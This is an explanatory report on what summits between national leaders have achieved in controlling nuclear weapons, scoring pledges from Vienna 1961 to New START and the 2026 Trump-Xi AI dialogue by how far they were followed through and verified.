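# What summits between national leaders have and have not achieved in controlling dangerous technologies

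## How can one tell whether a summit achieved anything?

A summit is a meeting of the heads of state or government of two or more countries. Since the 1950s, leaders have used summits to try to contain technologies that could do catastrophic harm: first nuclear weapons, then biological weapons, cyberattacks and now artificial intelligence (AI). Presidents Donald Trump of the United States and Xi Jinping of China met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents to each other.

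What became of earlier promises helps show how much to expect from ones like these, but that record needs careful reading because leaders nearly always call their own summits a success. After meeting Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump rated the day a 12 on a scale of zero to 10, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A better measure is follow-through, meaning a change in a state's behavior that an observer can trace to a commitment its leader made or endorsed. Follow-through is verifiable when the other party or an outside body can check it.

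### What leaders can produce

The weakest product of a summit is a joint statement of views the leaders share. In the recent Shenzhen declaration, for example, the three presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

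In a political commitment, a government promises a particular action without binding itself in law. *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a 2025 submission to the United Nations commission that studies international law, describes how American drafters mark the difference. They use "shall", "agree" and clauses on "entry into force" only in binding texts, and they avoid calling a non-binding text an "agreement". A president can make a political commitment without approval from Congress, which is much of its appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that since 2022 the Secretary of State has had to send Congress the significant ones. A multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI is among those reported. Congress exempted instruments that the Defense Department or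 the intelligence agencies conclude under their own authorities, so some promises about weapons may never appear on the public list.

Leaders can also order their officials to negotiate, often after fixing the main numbers themselves. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin did this at Helsinki in 1997, when they endorsed the outline of START III, a treaty that would have cut each side's long-range nuclear arsenal to roughly 2,000 warheads. The talks had to wait for the Russian parliament to ratify the previous treaty, START II. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton-Yeltsin Summit Announced* (1998) reported that the parliament put this off in June 1998. The two countries never concluded START III.

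The two strongest forms, executive agreements and treaties, bind a state in international law. An American president can conclude an executive agreement without sending it to the Senate as a treaty, relying on an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own constitutional powers, though the extent of those powers is disputed. A treaty in the American sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and other countries have their own requirements for ratification. The American and Russian presidents signed START II in January 1993, but Russia had still not ratified it five and a half years later.

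The legal status of a commitment is a poor guide to its effect, as two announcements in 1991 showed most clearly. In September, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers off the alert they had kept for decades. He also stood down 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines, all of which the recently signed START I treaty already marked for elimination. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev responded a week later by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. According to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997), the American steps took only a few days.

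### Who does the work

Officials work on a summit for months before and after the leaders' few hours together. Two weeks before Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998, Erlanger (1998) reported in *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* that the Asia director of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, was already there trying to complete the agenda. After a summit, the work passes to ministries, military commands and agencies. The White House fact sheet from that visit, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998), mostly lists future work for these bodies, such as yearly talks on avoiding incidents at sea, a seminar game on disaster relief and a working group on crime.

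Diplomats sort such talks into tracks. Track I is between officials, Track II is among private experts such as scientists, scholars and former officials, and Track 1.5 mixes the two groups. The 1998 fact sheet lists something close to each. The State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry would resume their dialogue on human rights (Track I), decision-makers and academics would meet at a symposium on administrative law (Track 1.5), and private organizations from both countries would hold a forum for "non-official discussions" of human rights (Track II).

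### A scale from 0 to 3

One can score a commitment by what came after it:

- 0: words only.
- 1: the parties set up a body or channel and used it.
- 2: a state changed its conduct, and evidence from outside that state shows it.
- 3: the parties checked the change through inspections or exchanges of data on which they had agreed.

The yearly US-Chinese talks on safety at sea score a 1 once officers meet, whatever they accomplish. The evidence for a 2 often comes from a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which arms controllers call national technical means. The stand-downs of 1991 would score about 2, since satellites can count submarines in port but reveal much less about the inside of a missile silo. A 3 usually requires on-site inspection, in which inspectors from the other party or an international body visit a declared or suspected site. The standard example is the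 INF Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of each other's missiles.

The score does not depend on the size of the danger. At the 1998 summit, China accepted visits to check that American high-technology exports were where they were supposed to be. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), Berger described a procedure of "visits and inspection", which could in principle earn a 3. The two presidents' nuclear promise, announced the same day, concerned a far larger danger but had no such procedure.

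The scale is hard to apply partly because leaders often sign what their officials have already settled, so it is hard to say how much credit the meeting deserves. The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998), held ten days after the Beijing summit, gives an example. Chinese observers were about to attend two American-hosted exercises in Hawaii and Alaska, and Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon said the two militaries had arranged this long before Clinton's trip. The trip had added a promise that Americans would also observe exercises in China, with the details still to be settled.

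A summit can still help by setting a deadline, since officials may settle things because their leaders are about to meet. Documents seldom show whether the officials would have finished without it. If a government rejected a proposal for years and then accepted it at the summit, that is some evidence that the summit contributed to the result.

Conduct may also change after a summit for reasons unrelated to it. In the mid-1990s, after several friendly meetings between American and Russian presidents, Russia typically kept only two of its 26 ballistic-missile submarines on patrol and most of its truck-mounted missiles in garages. Blair and colleagues attribute this apparent restraint to a shortage of money and trained crews. They argue that it increased the danger because missiles in port and in garages are easier to destroy, so Russia kept some of them ready to fire on the first warning of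 an attack.

### The promise not to aim missiles

Two pledges from the 1990s are good tests of the scale because they look at first like solid successes. In the *Moscow Declaration* (January 14, 1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would order the "detargeting" of their strategic (long-range) nuclear missiles by May 30. From then on, they added, neither country would run its nuclear forces day to day on the assumption that the other was an enemy. On June 27, 1998, Clinton and President Jiang Zemin of China announced in Beijing that their countries would not target the strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control" at each other.

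Detargeting is a change of settings in the computers that control a long-range missile. These computers store several possible targets or sets of targets, and a control setting selects one. Until 1994, the routine American setting came from war plans. According to a White House statement (1994), Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper missiles would instead hold no targeting information. The Minuteman III's older computer needs a constant alignment reference, so the military would aim that missile at the open ocean. According to the chronology in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*, the Pentagon reported on May 31, a day after the deadline, that the work was complete and 500 Minuteman IIIs were aimed at the sea.

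The 1994 promise stated what would be done, set a deadline and was announced as complete. Most summit promises have less than that. But it gave neither country a way to check that the other had complied. A missile's target is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, so deleting it changes nothing that a satellite could photograph. The US government said that Russia "has told the United States" its measures were comparable. Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official in the Russian Foreign Ministry, thought the problem could be solved. In The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, he described tamper-proof electronic tags on each missile's computer, which the other country could read by satellite link. He conceded that the tags would hardly work on a submerged submarine.

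Even a perfect inspection would have been out of date almost at once. Blair and colleagues write that missile commanders can reload target coordinates "within seconds", so an inspector who found a memory empty could not have known whether it was still empty five minutes later. Worse for the pledge, they add, a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its primary wartime target, which might be a silo in Montana or a command center in Washington. FAS's *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* describes the pledge's whole purpose as preventing an accidental strike on the other country.

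Clinton claimed much more in Beijing, saying that detargeting would "completely eliminate the prospect ever of any kind of accidental launch" (*The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998). Detargeting could not prevent an accidental launch, because it changes only where a missile goes. Detargeting the American Minutemen did bring a small gain, since a missile fired by mistake would probably have come down in the sea. If Blair and colleagues are right about the Russian missiles, Americans got no equivalent protection in return.

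Defenders had other, stronger arguments. Clinton said the 1998 pledge showed mutual confidence and would be a counterweight to India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests the month before. Jiang said it showed the world that the two countries were partners. Kozin accepted that officers could undo the 1994 change in minutes, but he thought it would relieve constant psychological pressure and hoped the other nuclear powers would join. To some extent they did. Britain detargeted its missiles on its own initiative, and China and Russia exchanged a pledge in 1994. In a January 2022 joint statement, archived by the American Presidency Project, the leaders of five nuclear powers reaffirmed that they were not targeting any state.

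The psychological argument has some merit. Officers who see an unexplained blip on a radar screen have minutes to decide what it is, and Blair and colleagues allow that a milder political climate should make them more willing to doubt the alarm. But that benefit comes from the better relationship, which the empty memory only symbolizes, and nobody can measure how much the symbol added. Some years later, Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* found that the United States and Russia had not significantly changed how they operated their nuclear forces, and that each still kept about a third of its strategic arsenal ready to launch.

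It is just as hard to decide who deserves credit. Kozin traced the idea to a small office in his own ministry after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. Yeltsin raised it with the United Nations in January 1992, he and Clinton discussed it at their Vancouver summit in April 1993, and experts from both sides then worked on it for months. At the Moscow summit of 1994, the leaders therefore announced what officials had prepared, but the Vancouver summit had helped start that work. It seems fairest to credit the two summits jointly.

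The Beijing summit deserves more credit for its pledge that the two countries would not aim nuclear missiles at each other, but that pledge changed less. Diamond reported in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that China had resisted the American proposal, insisting that the United States first promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China and Russia had paired the same two promises in 1994. In June 1998 China dropped the condition, and Clinton said he had conceded nothing on first use. The approaching visit, the first by an American president since the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, was probably a large part of the reason, though the South Asian tests gave both governments a separate one. The United States, however, had nothing left to do. Bacon told reporters that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, though he thought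 some details with China might still need working out. When a reporter asked whether "respective control" covered weapons at NATO bases in Europe, Berger said it meant all missiles under American control and would not be more specific.

On a strict reading, both pledges score 0 because they created no new body or channel, provided for no inspections, and left no outside evidence that anything changed. That score is probably too harsh for the American half of the 1994 pledge. The Pentagon gave a date, a number and an awkward technical exception, and the government's 2010 review of nuclear policy endorsed the continuing practice of aiming at the open ocean, according to NTI, a nuclear security organization. A government that was bluffing would have had little reason to do this. For the Russian and Chinese halves, outsiders have only those governments' word. A pledge that scores 0 may therefore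 still have led to a change that outsiders cannot show.

In Moscow on the same day in 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin made a different kind of promise with President Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet missiles. This one could be checked by counting warheads. The annex to the *Trilateral Statement* (National Security Archive, 1994) required at least 200 warheads to leave Ukraine for Russia within ten months and let Ukrainian representatives monitor the dismantling. Blair and colleagues wanted to apply the same principle to missiles on alert by removing their warheads. Reversing this would take weeks, satellites could observe the work, and inspectors already had the right under START to confirm that the warheads were gone.

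## Which summits led to verified cuts in nuclear weapons?

American leaders signed treaties with Soviet or Russian leaders in Washington in 1987, Moscow in 1991 and Prague in 2010, and inspectors went on to confirm cuts in nuclear forces under all three. The 1986 Reykjavik summit ended with nothing signed, but much of what the leaders offered there went into the first two treaties.

| Meeting or decision | What the leaders promised | How the other side could check | Score |
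|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1961 | Nothing on weapons | – | 0 |
| Moscow, 1972 (SALT I and ABM Treaty) | Caps on missile launchers and missile defenses | Satellites and other national technical means | 2 |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Nothing signed | – | 0 on the day |
| Washington, 1987 (INF Treaty) | To destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections and data exchange | 3 |
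| Moscow, 1991 (START I) | To cut long-range forces to 6,000 counted warheads each | Inspections and data exchange | 3 |
| Parallel announcements, 1991–92 (no meeting) | To withdraw or destroy most short-range nuclear weapons | No agreed method | 2 |
| Prague, 2010 (New START) | To cut to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Inspections and data exchange | 3, until Russia's suspension in 2023 |
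| Singapore, 2018 | Complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula | No agreed method | 1 |
| Hanoi, 2019 | Nothing | – | 0 |

### Limits without inspectors

John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961. American and Soviet officials had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958 and still disagreed about how to verify compliance. Khrushchev would accept only three on-site inspections a year, and he wanted the body monitoring the ban to include a Soviet member who could block its decisions. The leaders did not resolve the disagreement, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

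Inspection remained the main obstacle to agreement for a generation. By the late 1980s, the United States had been proposing on-site inspections to Moscow for more than 30 years, but few agreements included them, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.

In Moscow in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that each country could check from outside, by satellite. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each to defend only two sites against missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The reasoning was that a country has less need to build more missiles if it is sure the ones it has will get through. An interim agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five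 years. Silos and submarines are large enough to count from space, and both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

Negotiators had worked on the texts for two and a half years. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and his Soviet counterparts were still settling points about submarines and silo sizes during the summit, so the deadline evidently helped them finish.

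The two agreements earn a 2. The Soviet Union took old launchers out of service to make room for new submarines, and American satellites could observe this, but neither agreement cut the arsenals. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries were fitting several warheads to each missile, so the totals kept rising. In 1983 American analysts used satellite images to spot one serious violation, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty prohibited it. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

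### Reykjavik, 1986

Talks in Geneva had stalled when Mikhail Gorbachev asked Ronald Reagan for "a quick one-on-one meeting, let us say in Iceland or in ...". They met in Reykjavik less than a month later. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains the preparatory papers of both governments. Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan to expect no real agreement, only groundwork for a later summit. The best result his department foresaw was a ceiling on ballistic-missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. Gorbachev, meanwhile, was telling his staff that his ultimate goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons.

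On the first morning Gorbachev offered to halve both countries' strategic arms. He also offered to remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to limit the Soviet ones in Asia. In return, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep any work on space-based defenses inside laboratories. He aimed the last condition at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the program Reagan had announced in 1983 to develop a shield against ballistic missiles.

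By the second afternoon the two sides were exchanging typed drafts. Shultz sent the wording to the American negotiators in Geneva ten days later, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986). With one addition that Gorbachev made aloud, about what should happen after ten years, the last offers compare as follows:

| | Soviet offer | Final American offer |
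|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | The same |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| ABM Treaty | Neither side withdraws for ten years | The same |
| Testing of defenses | Space components in laboratories only | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate what comes next | Either side may deploy defenses unless both agree otherwise |

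The difference in the second row looks large because the American text would have spared bombers, in which the United States was strong. The leaders got past it in a few minutes. According to the State Department's notes, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan said eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him. Gorbachev answered that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

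Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on the fourth row, which concerned SDI. Reagan said that he had promised Americans he would not give it up, and that research has to leave the laboratory at some point. He saw the shield as insurance in case a "madman" built nuclear weapons after everyone else had given them up, and he offered to share it. He asked why anyone would mind a defense against missiles if none were left.

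That argument was good for the eleventh year but weaker for the years before it. While both countries were dismantling their missiles, each would have had fewer left to retaliate with, so even an imperfect defense would have mattered more. Gorbachev's objection was largely about this period. He said he could not announce reductions at home while the United States ran tests to develop a space defense that could destroy the remaining Soviet force. Reagan called it a dispute over one word and asked him to give way as a favor. Gorbachev replied that he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but that this was a matter of principle. The meeting broke up soon afterwards.

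The two men also disagreed about what the ABM Treaty already allowed. Reagan acknowledged that people had read it both strictly and liberally from the beginning, and wanted to leave the question to negotiators. Gorbachev wanted the strict reading put in writing. During the night, one of his advisers, Georgy Arbatov, had told the American delegation that its position required "an exceptional level of trust", and neither government had that much trust in the other.

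By October 30, Gorbachev and the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, were discussing a new position that would allow testing in the air and at ground sites but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that he had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula, but too late for a deal because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to cripple the White House. This may overstate how close the two sides were, since Reagan had refused to rule out tests in space and nobody knows whether he would have accepted the compromise. In November, Shultz declined to discuss the Soviet ideas about what the treaty permitted.

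It is also doubtful that either leader could have delivered the whole bargain. The American military chiefs warned that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. Reagan's follow-up directive of November 3 kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out the abolition of all nuclear weapons.

Less ambitious concessions survived. The two sides had provisionally agreed that each could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles worldwide, with none in Europe, and Gorbachev had accepted on-site inspection in principle. Their experts, working overnight, had also agreed to limit long-range forces to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. START I adopted these limits five years later.

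### What the INF Treaty destroyed

These missiles had been a source of conflict for a decade. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to offer negotiations and, from late 1983, to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. Moscow refused, and its negotiators walked out in November 1983.

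According to the history published with the text of the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the Soviet government announced on February 28, 1987, after the Reykjavik summit, that it would accept a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, so SDI was no longer an obstacle. American negotiators presented a draft four days later. In April, Gorbachev suggested to Shultz that the two countries also eliminate shorter-range missiles, and in July he gave up the 100 warheads he would have kept under the terms discussed at Reykjavik. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany promised in August to dismantle 72 older West German missiles once the superpowers had scrapped theirs, which removed another obstacle. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on December 8.

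A total ban also made cheating easier to recognize, because any missile found after the deadline was a violation. If each side had kept 100 warheads, an inspector who found a missile would have had to determine whether it was legal.

Each government handed over a list of its missiles, with locations and technical details, and updated it every six months. Inspectors then checked the lists in several ways:

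- **Baseline inspections.** From July 1988, ten-person teams had 60 days to visit the declared sites, 130 on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side, and compare what they found with the lists.
- **Elimination inspections.** Teams watched crews burn, cut up or explode the missiles.
- **Closeout inspections.** Teams confirmed that a base or factory had stopped all work on banned missiles.
- **Short-notice inspections.** Each side could make 20 of these visits a year to listed sites for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five.
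- **Factory monitoring.** Up to 30 inspectors lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and another at Magna, Utah, and checked vehicles leaving the gates around the clock. Votkinsk needed watching because the Soviet Union could go on making a permitted missile that looked much like part of a banned one.

The United States had to build an organization to do this. Harahan describes early plans for up to 400 staff and an annual budget of more than $120 million. In their first full year under the treaty, the two countries together could carry out more than 340 inspections. By comparison, five inspections took place in 1987 under the Stockholm Document, an earlier agreement on military exercises in Europe.

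By May 1991, crews had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists them by type, including 654 SS-20s and 443 American cruise missiles, and the number destroyed matches the number declared for every type. American inspectors watched the destruction of the Soviet missiles, so this promise clearly earns a 3. However, the treaty allowed each side to remove the nuclear device from a missile before destroying it, so the cut in missiles did not necessarily reduce the number of warheads.

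The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and neither government could still send inspectors to check. In early 2019 Russia displayed the missile to foreign officers, but the Americans did not attend, and a static display could not show how far the missile could fly.

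In December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply with the INF Treaty. President Trump also wanted to leave because the treaty did not bind China (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The United States withdrew on August 2, 2019. Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible" (Bugos, 2019), while the Russian Foreign Ministry (2019) accused Washington of basing its case on deliberately misleading information. According to FAS, the United States tested a missile of the formerly banned range 16 days after withdrawing. This suggests it was ready to leave, though it does not clear Russia of the charge of violating the treaty.

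### From START I to the end of New START

The INF Treaty covered a small part of the two arsenals. START I, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on July 31, 1991, covered the long-range weapons. Each side agreed to cut its long-range forces to 6,000 warheads, counted under agreed rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Harahan records that American officials had told Congress in 1988 that the INF inspections were a precursor to START's, and the new treaty's verification rules were based heavily on them. The two sides also agreed to exchange data from missile test flights, which the INF Treaty had not required.

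The START I talks took nine years, and the Soviet Union dissolved within five months of the signing. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited some of its missiles, joined the treaty and gave them up. The treaty came into force in December 1994, and the United States and Russia had met its limits by December 2001. It scores a 3. The Russian government evidently valued the treaty enough to keep the Soviet Union's promises.

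In Moscow in July 2009, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed on a range for the limits in a successor to START I, which expired that December. They signed the new treaty, New START, in Prague in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so the actual number of warheads could be somewhat higher.

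Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. At bases with deployed missiles, the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which satellites cannot do. The two countries also exchanged full lists of their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Both met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that American officials still judged Russia compliant in 2022.

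Inspections stopped before the treaty ended. The two governments suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data, though it promised to stay within the limits. The United States then had to rely mainly on its satellites, which made small violations hard to rule out. According to Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*, a later American report concluded that Russia had probably not gone far beyond the limits in 2024 but might have exceeded 1,550 warheads for part of the year. The promise had scored a 3 but was now closer to a 2.

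New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep respecting its main limits while the United States and Russia negotiated, but Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, argued for the administration that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible, because China was building up its arsenal without limits (quoted in Cook, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*, 2026).

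China complicates any new agreement between the United States and Russia, but it has just over 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each. Putin's offer would have put the United States at little disadvantage while it tried to bring China in. The offer would not have restored inspections, however, so the United States would still have had to rely on Russia's word and its own satellites. By December 2026, the United States had not begun negotiations with Russia or China.

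### Fast cuts without a treaty

The largest reductions came without a summit or a treaty. On September 27, 1991, Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. These are short-range arms for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells. In the same speech, he took bombers off alert and said he would remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev largely matched him on October 5, and Boris Yeltsin, by then leading an independent Russia, confirmed and slightly extended the promises in January 1992.

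After the failed Moscow coup in August, Bush wanted to move quickly because he and his advisers worried that the Soviet government might lose control of weapons scattered across its republics. Gorbachev shared the fear. Sokov and Potter describe in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* how a movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize nuclear weapons in this period. A treaty would have taken years. Gorbachev proposed one with verification, but the United States was not ready to negotiate it, and the Soviet Union fell apart soon afterwards.

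Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries reduced their tactical weapons by at least 25,000, a larger cut than any treaty has achieved. Koch writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the whole American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994. The United States finished carrying out its pledges in 2003, five years late.

What Russia did is less clear. The presidents had promised to cut their arsenals by certain shares without saying how large those arsenals were, and they had not agreed to inspections or exchanges of data. Both countries also promised to move some warheads to "central storage". Americans took this to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that would use the warheads, whereas Russia meant any site under a particular department of its defense ministry, including some at naval bases.

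In 2004 Russia announced that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent. It also said that year that it no longer considered itself bound by the pledges, though it apparently finished the cuts two or three years later. In 2007 a Russian general said the 75 percent cut exceeded the original pledges, which came to only 64 percent. But CIA analysts had calculated in November 1991 that Gorbachev's pledges alone would remove almost 75 percent, according to a summary by the Center for History and New Media. Without a starting figure, nobody outside Russia can say which is right. Using an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet tactical weapons in 1991, Sokov and Potter put the Russian stockpile at about 5,000 by the early 2000s.

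A score of 2 seems fair. The governments of the other former Soviet republics could see that the last tactical weapons had left their territory by mid-1992, and independent estimates agree that the Russian total fell steeply. Sokov and Potter judge the initiatives a success, and they are right, judging by the numbers. But the promises never faced a hard test, because both presidents wanted to get rid of weapons that had become a danger to their own countries, and neither had much to gain by cheating.

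### Trump and Kim

Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore in June 2018. The two had threatened each other with nuclear war months earlier, and their officials had not agreed on what North Korea would give up, in what order, or who would check. The leaders signed a short statement in which Kim committed to work toward the complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula. Governments had disputed for years what that phrase meant, and the statement did not define it.

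After the summit, Trump called off large military exercises with South Korea. Outsiders could confirm that Kim tested no long-range missiles until 2022, but he had announced this pause in April, before the summit. Officials held further talks on the nuclear program, but North Korea kept producing material for bombs, so the score is 1.

The second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended early. Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon in exchange for relief from the most damaging United Nations sanctions. Trump wanted him to include other sites and thought he was asking for too much relief. American negotiators had complained beforehand that their North Korean counterparts had no authority to discuss nuclear weapons, so the leaders were learning each other's real terms almost for the first time. Another round of talks between officials, in Stockholm in October, collapsed within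 a day.

Reykjavik suggests that a summit can be useful even if officials have not nearly finished an agreement beforehand. Like Trump and Kim, Reagan and Gorbachev met on short notice, with no agreed text, and went home without a deal. But delegations in Geneva had been working since 1985 on intermediate-range missiles, long-range weapons and defenses, and they could take up whatever was usable from the summit. Trump and Kim had no such teams in place, which partly explains the difference.

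### Were the leaders decisive?

Savranskaya and Blanton make the strongest case that the meetings themselves mattered. In their collection of the summit transcripts from 1985 to 1991, they argue that the meetings set off a process of learning on both sides, and that Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986 reduced Moscow's sense of threat. On the flight home from Iceland, Gorbachev told his staff that he was now more of an optimist and understood Reagan's problems at home. But two days later he described Reagan to the Politburo as a man with a "caveman outlook". He may have been performing for colleagues who distrusted concessions, but the conflicting remarks make it hard to tell what he had privately learned.

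The INF Treaty was close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, four years before his first summit with a Soviet leader, so a skeptic could credit it to pressure from NATO's missiles, the weak Soviet economy and the work of officials. All of these contributed, but they don't explain the timing. The Soviet economy was already in trouble in 1983, when Moscow responded to the same offer and the same missiles by walking out of the talks. The difference by 1987 was that Gorbachev was in charge. Economic strain also helps explain why Moscow wanted fewer missiles, but it is a weaker explanation for why it let 30 Americans live outside one of its missile factories.

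Gorbachev was therefore probably indispensable, but the summits may not have been. He needed calmer relations abroad to pursue reform at home, and he had begun to accept inspectors before Reykjavik. In the summer of 1986 his government let American scientists set up seismometers near its main nuclear test site, and in September it signed the Stockholm Document, which let foreign officers inspect military exercises with no right of refusal. He decided in Moscow, four months after the summit, to stop tying the INF Treaty to SDI, which made the treaty possible. His scientists had told him before Reykjavik that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile shield cheaply, so their advice alone cannot explain the timing of his decision. Seeing for himself that Reagan would not move on SDI may have been part of the reason, though he also had less to hope for from a president weakened by scandal.

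Officials were sometimes an obstacle. During the night session at Reykjavik, the American experts kept negotiating from their government's January proposals, although Gorbachev's offer that morning had made them out of date. On their own, the experts would probably have produced something like the modest ceiling on warheads that Shultz's staff had hoped for. But ideas that only the two leaders supported, such as abolishing all nuclear weapons, disappeared from American policy within weeks.

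Summits also gave officials deadlines. The US Senate approved the INF Treaty on May 27, 1988. The next day the two governments exchanged the last notes the senators had demanded, and on June 1 Reagan and Gorbachev brought the treaty into force at their summit in Moscow. The Senate would probably have moved more slowly if Reagan had not been about to arrive there.

Trump's record shows how little a leader's wishes can achieve without such machinery. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) that Trump "really hates nuclear weapons" and has since the 1980s. He has held summits with the leaders of Russia, China and North Korea, but the INF Treaty and New START both ended during his two terms, and he has signed no treaty to replace either.

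## Have leaders' declarations and hotlines made accidental nuclear war less likely?

Even with much smaller arsenals, a false alarm, a launch that no leader ordered, or a crisis in which two governments misread each other could start a nuclear war that nobody wants. Since 1963 governments have set up direct lines and warning systems to reduce this danger, and their leaders have repeatedly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. The lines and warnings have probably helped a little, but the case for the declarations is weaker. Both judgments are rough because nobody can count the wars that did not happen, and the best evidence is how governments behaved when tensions were high.

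### One sentence, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In November 1985 he and Gorbachev put the sentence into the joint statement of their Geneva summit, which the Reagan Library (1985) reproduces. It was bolder to say this then than it is now, because a few years earlier a Pentagon planning document had called for forces that could prevail in a long nuclear war, and each government suspected the other of believing it could win one. At Geneva the two leaders also renounced military superiority and asked experts to study centers for reducing nuclear risk, which opened in 1988. They repeated the sentence that year in Moscow, in a joint statement that Alpha History prints in abridged form.

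Leaders then made little use of the sentence for three decades. Russia proposed reviving it in 2018, but the first Trump administration did not take up the offer. President Joe Biden did, and he and Putin reaffirmed the sentence in Geneva in June 2021. The White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021) also promised a dialogue to prepare for future arms control. Dozens of experts and former officials had urged both steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue*. Washington's main concern was what would follow New START, while Moscow also wanted to discuss missile defenses. Their officials met three times before the United States broke off the dialogue over the invasion of Ukraine. The 2021 statement therefore scores a 1.

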